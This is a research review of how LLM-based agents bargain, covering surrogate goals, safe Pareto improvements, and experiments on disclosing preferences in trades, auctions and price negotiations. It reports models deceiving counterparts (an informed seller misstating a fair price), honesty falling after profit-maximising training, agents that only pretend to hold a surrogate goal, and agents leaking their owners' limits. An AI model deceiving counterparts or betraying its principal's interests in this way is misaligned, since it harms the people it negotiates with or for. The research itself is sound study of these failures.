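*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can have his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and the same loss to herself if the threat fails, but Bob isn't harmed if she carries it out.

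Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to 70% of threats. Each threat to advertise then costs him 0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $510 on average, while each threat to burn money costs him only 0.7 × $300 = $210.

If the agent treats the two threats identically, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising. But then a threatener who overlooked the surrogate goal would meet more resistance and might carry out the threat.

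Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Bob would like an agent that only pretends to care, because he loses nothing when it refuses her demand and she burns her money. If she suspects the agent is pretending, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. The surrogate goal therefore protects Bob only if Alice can check the agent's real preferences or the rule it follows.

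Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could adopt this surrogate goal. The researchers wanted each model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it gave in to the corresponding ordinary threats. Just explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

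The surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the agent does. For example, Bob wouldn't want the agent to campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. In situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. But the procedure depended on the model's cooperation, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The experiments measured only how the targets responded, not whether a threatener would find the surrogate goal credible.

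### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim. Each country is therefore better off arming, whatever the other does.

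Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts. Both representatives will arm, and if both also demand the desert, there will be a war. The parliaments can't predict whether this will happen, and they may be unable to agree on a compromise because each may expect the other side to back down.

The two countries can instead tell their representatives to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to act as if a clash of unarmed demands were as bad as war. The table shows both countries' payoffs.

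| What the representatives do | Result if both are armed | Result the representatives act on when unarmed | What the countries really get when unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But if they clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the equilibrium where each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that this is the equilibrium, because the change helps in a clash and makes no difference otherwise.

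Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. As in a program equilibrium, each parliament's instruction must also apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because otherwise one country could arm and invade the other.

The safety requirement rules out some attractive deals. Suppose two representatives would settle on payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time and 0 and 4 the other half, for an average of 2 each. A compromise that always gave both 3 would raise both averages, but whoever would have received 4 would be worse off.

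Players can find more safe improvements if they can make payments. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games, in which players choose symbolic moves and commit to real actions that depend on those moves. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving at each other. Then both swerve and make payments that leave each with the payoff their papers imply. If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to an outside bettor and ends up with 3 − 12 = −9.

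The drivers face the same incentives as on the road, so they should write what they would have done there. If each dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, and the right to collect the 24 is worth about 0.67. The drivers sell that right to the bettor in advance and share the proceeds, so both gain regardless of what they write. The bettor must have no way to influence what they write, and the drivers must not learn the price until afterwards, in case it changes what they expect of each other.

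### Choosing an improvement

Agents may agree that conflict is wasteful but want different safe improvements. In the desert dispute, suppose the countries could also replace war with a peaceful annexation by the first country. The first country would prefer this, and the second would prefer the original replacement. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a country can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still gain, because every proposal removes the war. But a country known to accept any proposal will always get the version it likes less.

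Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common this problem is by generating 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. The table shows the share of all games in each category.

| What players can commit to | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives different goals and options | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
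| Acting on the result of a token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| A token game, plus destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| A token game, plus paying each other | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make safe improvements far more common, but only one player can gain in 71% of the games that have them. The other player neither gains nor loses by agreeing, so they could hold out for a concession. The games have random payoffs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real disputes have safe improvements.

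Renegotiation may reduce the need to agree on a particular improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players submit programs that look for a better outcome when their original demands clash. Under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the desert dispute, a country that fully concedes gets 0, which is better than the −3 it gets from war.

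### When safety changes what agents demand

A safe improvement can change behaviour if agents know about it in advance. Suppose the first country's parliament chooses its representative after learning that a clash will be harmless. A representative who demands the desert will now bring the country 1 if the other side also demands it and 2 if it doesn't. One who refrains will bring it 0 or 1. The parliament should therefore pick someone who always demands, and if the other parliament does the same, each country gets 1. This is better than war, but a country that would have won the desert without a fight gets 1 less than it would have. The improvement is safe only if the representatives are as cautious as they would have been without it.

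Bob faces a similar temptation. Once Alice threatens only to burn money, an agent that never gives in would reduce his average loss from $210 to zero. Alice would then gain nothing by burning her money, so if she foresees this, she will threaten him with advertisements instead. To reassure her, Bob has to show that he chose how readily the agent gives in as if she were still threatening advertisements, for example by fixing this before he gave the agent the surrogate goal.

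Surrogate goals could also make threats more common. If Alice cares only about money, her incentive to threaten Bob is unchanged. But someone who would hesitate to run a smear campaign, out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit, might be willing to burn some of her own money. The surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss per threat from $510 to $210, so he would be worse off if threats became more than about 2.4 times as frequent.

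## What language-model negotiators do with each other's preferences

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Each agent then got $100 to spend and negotiated in a shared chat channel, where people could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

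A negotiating agent needs to know its owner's limit to decide which offers to accept, but it doesn't need to reveal it. One agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike. Another, selling a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repairs, asked for $75, and they settled on $65. Anthropic didn't vary what the agents knew about each other, so we can't tell whether the announcement raised the price.

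The company did vary how capable the agents were. It ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. People may therefore not notice when their agent gets them a worse price, so measuring the effect of exposing preferences requires experiments in which researchers know both sides' true values.

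### Finding good trades and claiming the gains

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the main experiments, copies of the same model played each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain. The researchers kept the markets and rules fixed and changed only what the agents knew about each other. Some agents knew nothing about the other side's values, some had coarse information, such as which good the other side valued more, and some had full information, meaning the exact values.

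In the first game, two agents exchange goods. Suppose A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 10 and each Y at 90, while B values each X at 60 and each Y at 40. If A trades its three X for B's three Y, A gains 240 and B gains 60. B could instead offer only one Y for the three X. B would then gain 140 and A would gain 60, so the total would fall from 300 to 200. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer like this extractive, because it increases the proposer's gain but reduces the other side's gain and the total.

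If B knows only that A prefers Y, the counteroffer is risky, because A might value X at 40 and Y at 60 and would then lose 60 by accepting. If B can see A's exact values, it knows that A would still gain from the deal.

Each model played 90 markets of this kind under each condition, with up to eight messages per negotiation. The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that four of the models achieved.

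| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trades when they knew only which good the other side preferred, so exact values could hardly improve their trades but could help them claim a larger share. In the markets where B had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation with full information. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had more to learn about which trades were worth making. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with full information, but its better trades more than made up for them.

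To separate these effects, Erdogan and colleagues compared the best offer either agent made with the deal the agents reached. If one agent proposes the swap worth 300 in the example and they settle on the one worth 200, the gap is a third of the maximum. Full information often widened this gap, even when it improved the best offer.

Exact values became more useful as trading grew more complicated. With ten goods instead of two, full information beat coarse information for nine of the ten models, raising GPT-5.1's gains from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. It made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. But conversation could partly replace disclosure. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with no information about each other, but by only 2.8 when they had full information.

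Erdogan and colleagues also gave the values to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to propose the trade with the largest total gain. The two agents could only accept or reject its proposal. All four models tested this way came close to the maximum gain when the mediator had exact values. In direct negotiation over the same markets, they did better with coarse information than with exact values. The mediator had a different goal as well as different information, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the values away from the negotiators.

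### Bargaining over one price

In the second game, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item. With coarse information, they know only that some price would benefit both. Erdogan and colleagues scored each result by the product of the two sides' gains, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a 94–6 split about 0.23. Each model played 30 negotiations per condition, half of them with the seller moving first.

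When the agents could exchange only two messages, one agent named a price and the other accepted or rejected it. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first got 68.8% of the surplus with coarse information and 97.3% with full information. When the buyer moved first, the sellers' share fell from 27.4% with coarse information to 0.4% with full information. With full information, the first movers behaved almost exactly like the owner of the painting, who could see the buyer's limit and name a final price.

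Full information also prevented some failures. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and most of the surplus went to one side.

Longer conversations usually made the division more even. Under full information, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Even with six messages, its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they moved first and 17.4% when they didn't.

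### Auctions in which everyone asks for too much

The third game is an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, agents know how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost. Each model played 30 markets per condition.

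| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Share of possible gains, full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyer often bid less than the seller asked. Suppose a buyer values the item at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If they don't know each other's values, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller might ask for 55, so they trade at 60. If both can see the surplus of 40, the buyer might bid 50 and the seller might ask for 70, so they don't trade.

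Under full information, sellers in all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers in nine bid further below their values. This did the most damage where every worthwhile trade had a wide margin, because both sides had more surplus to compete for. Full efficiency is impossible with hidden valuations under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but revealing them doesn't guarantee it. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, any price in between is an equilibrium if both sides expect it, and agents who submit a single price without talking have no way to agree on one.

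### Knowing more and getting less

In standard models of bargaining where one side has private information, an agent that knows both limits does better than one that knows only its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the opposite for all five language models tested. Two copies of the same model bargained for up to six rounds over cheap goods such as rice. Each round worked like the earlier game of sealed offers, except that both sides also sent a message. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew the range it came from. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus over 80 trials per condition.

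| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so ignorance mainly affected the price. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit asked for more. Suppose a seller of rice will accept $1.90, but the buyer knows only that the limit is somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer may open at $1.30, not knowing that the offer is hopeless. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66–71% of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. Informed agents facing uninformed ones opened slightly less aggressively than they did when both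 sides knew everything, and then conceded more.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's position to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. But the uninformed agents had not bound themselves to anything, and they made larger concessions than agents under full information, so a tougher opponent might have gained by waiting. The informed agents tried to mislead. In one trial, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A language model that judged the conversations rated informed agents' honesty at about 1.0 to 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (openness even against their own interest). Their misleading claims didn't get them a better price than the uninformed side.

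In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in a model's written reasoning. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table gives results from 100 trials per condition, where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

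| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is hard to explain by chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be due to chance.

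The agents had understood the lists. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right about roughly 70% or more of the priorities they attributed to the seller. But when agents gave the other side something it wanted, they usually didn't get anything they valued in return. Sellers who let the buyer have the preferred model or interior ended up with about the same price, within $1,000, as sellers who got their own way. In trades like the one open to the client and supplier in the earlier example, agents often made their own concession without asking for the other side's.

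The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. Knowing the priorities did make deals more efficient, but the agents who had this information didn't capture the gain.

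### What training for profit changes

A model may learn to exploit what it knows if training rewards it for doing so. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share of the surplus, then had it bargain with an untrained copy.

Buyers that trained while knowing both sides' price limits lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus when they bargained under the same conditions. Sellers that trained with the same knowledge raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. The trained agents' honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although nothing in the training rewarded deception.

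Trained buyers and sellers gained in different ways. When the researchers let agents exchange only prices, without messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer said. Trained sellers relied on aggressive prices. Without messages, they still got higher prices in the deals they made, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

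When a single model was trained in both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split, and failed negotiations reduced the total gain by up to 14% of the surplus. These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first. Before training, this model also didn't show the advantage for uninformed agents seen in the other five models, so the experiment doesn't show that training would reverse that advantage in a larger model.

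### A counterpart that uses everything it hears

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much is lost when an agent discloses a limit that the other side is sure to exploit. The agent negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits, and must not accept anything worse than that person's limit. A fixed program decides the counterpart's offers. It normally improves its offer step by step, but if the agent reveals the person's limit, the program offers exactly that and refuses to go further.

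A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret captured 0.70 of the surplus that a faithful agent could have obtained. When Liu had the same agent add one sentence stating its limit, its surplus fell to 0.00, because every agreement was exactly at the limit. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 82% to 60%.

Language models often make the mistake of revealing their limit, the worst deal they may accept. Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights on 1,435 scenarios each, and the models revealed their limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, depending on the model. In one case, a company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that it needed at least $145, and got $145. All but one of the models revealed their limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. The exception was the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which revealed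 its limit in only 2% of scenarios but accepted a deal worse than its limit in 26%.

The models mostly volunteered this information. Some counterparts tried to extract secrets by asking directly about the limit or inventing a reason to ask for other private facts, but this raised the rate at which models revealed the limit by only 1 percentage point.

Liu also added a sentence revealing the limit to two models' first messages. One model's surplus fell by 0.30 and the other's by 0.32 in scenarios where they reached agreement both with and without the sentence and had not otherwise revealed the limit. They lost less than the rule-based agent partly because they had captured less of the surplus to begin with.

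Preventing disclosure was difficult. Liu tested a checklist of the agent's duties and software that blocked unauthorised agreements on one model, and neither significantly improved its behaviour. The software checked the agent's actions but not its messages, so the agent could still reveal the limit. Another set of instructions reduced breaches of duty, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 59% to 26%.

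### Private demand and visible impatience

The preference that matters most may be one an agent reveals through its opening offer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied buyers and sellers negotiating the quantity of a product and the total payment. The buyers knew whether demand was high or low, while the sellers thought the two were equally likely. A buyer with high demand would want to appear to have low demand, because the seller would then ask for less.

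In theory, a seller who goes first should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and infer from a refusal that demand is low. Language models playing the seller instead opened at 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between typical high and low demand. Buyers who went first largely revealed their demand, proposing 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. High-demand buyers sometimes imitated low-demand ones, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts the most imitation.

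In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations between copies of nine models, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium.

Both sides also knew how much each lost by waiting. In one version, each round of delay cut a deal's value to 40% of its previous level for the buyer and 90% for the seller. The theory predicts that the buyer will get about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40.2%. When the seller was more impatient, buyers got 70.9% instead of the predicted 91%. The side known to be more impatient got the smaller share, as the theory predicts, but the models split the surplus more evenly than predicted.

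Liang and Xu point out that an owner can choose how patient an agent is, just as a firm can hire an eager manager. A buyer who would lose a lot by waiting could tell its agent to bargain as if delay hardly mattered. In the experiment, this tactic works because the prompt gives both agents the same figures. Outside the experiment, the seller would need some reason to believe the agent was that patient.

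### Why exposure costs so much in some experiments and so little in others

Liu's program was deliberately harsher than current models. The informed models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, for example, got less than half of the surplus. The fall from 0.70 to 0.00 is therefore a worst case, but the trained version of Qwen3-8B suggests that a company could move its agents closer to that worst case by rewarding them for profit. An agent usually can't tell how the other side was trained.

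The rules also determine how useful the information is. When Erdogan and colleagues told only the seller both limits and allowed two messages, sellers who made the offer gained more than with coarse information in all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, sellers gained the same or less in nine of the models. Knowing the other side's limit is most useful to an agent that can name a final price. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, both sides always named prices simultaneously, so neither could make a final offer. Their informed agents also knew that a deal was always possible, which may have made them more willing to settle.

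When only one side saw the exact values, it got a larger share of the gains in all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested this way. The auctions show a different danger, since both sides can lose when they can see each other's preferences.

Newer models don't consistently exploit information more than older ones. In the trading game, full information helped Grok 4.3 but hurt Grok 4.7. In six-message bargaining, it lowered GPT-5.1's average score from 0.77 to 0.57 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. Among Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models, uninformed buyers did worse with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.2, but uninformed sellers did better. The generations differ more clearly in basic mistakes, which older models make more often. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models, from the previous generation, agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations,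 compared with none for the strongest group.

Most of these results come from a model playing against itself, which can hide its weaknesses. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, which could reflect strong buying or weak selling. Against models from other companies, it was a weak seller that kept only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but got 67% as a buyer against other companies' models. In auctions, full information also did harm when different models played each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, and every pairing lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points of the possible gains. This included the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had gained from full information when it played itself.

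The prompts in these experiments also gave each agent an exact measure of what it wanted, and usually told it to care about nothing else. In Project Deal, the agents had to work from a short interview, and one of them bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Such agents can misrepresent their owners' preferences unintentionally, so a counterpart that could see an agent's preferences perfectly might still be wrong about its owner's.
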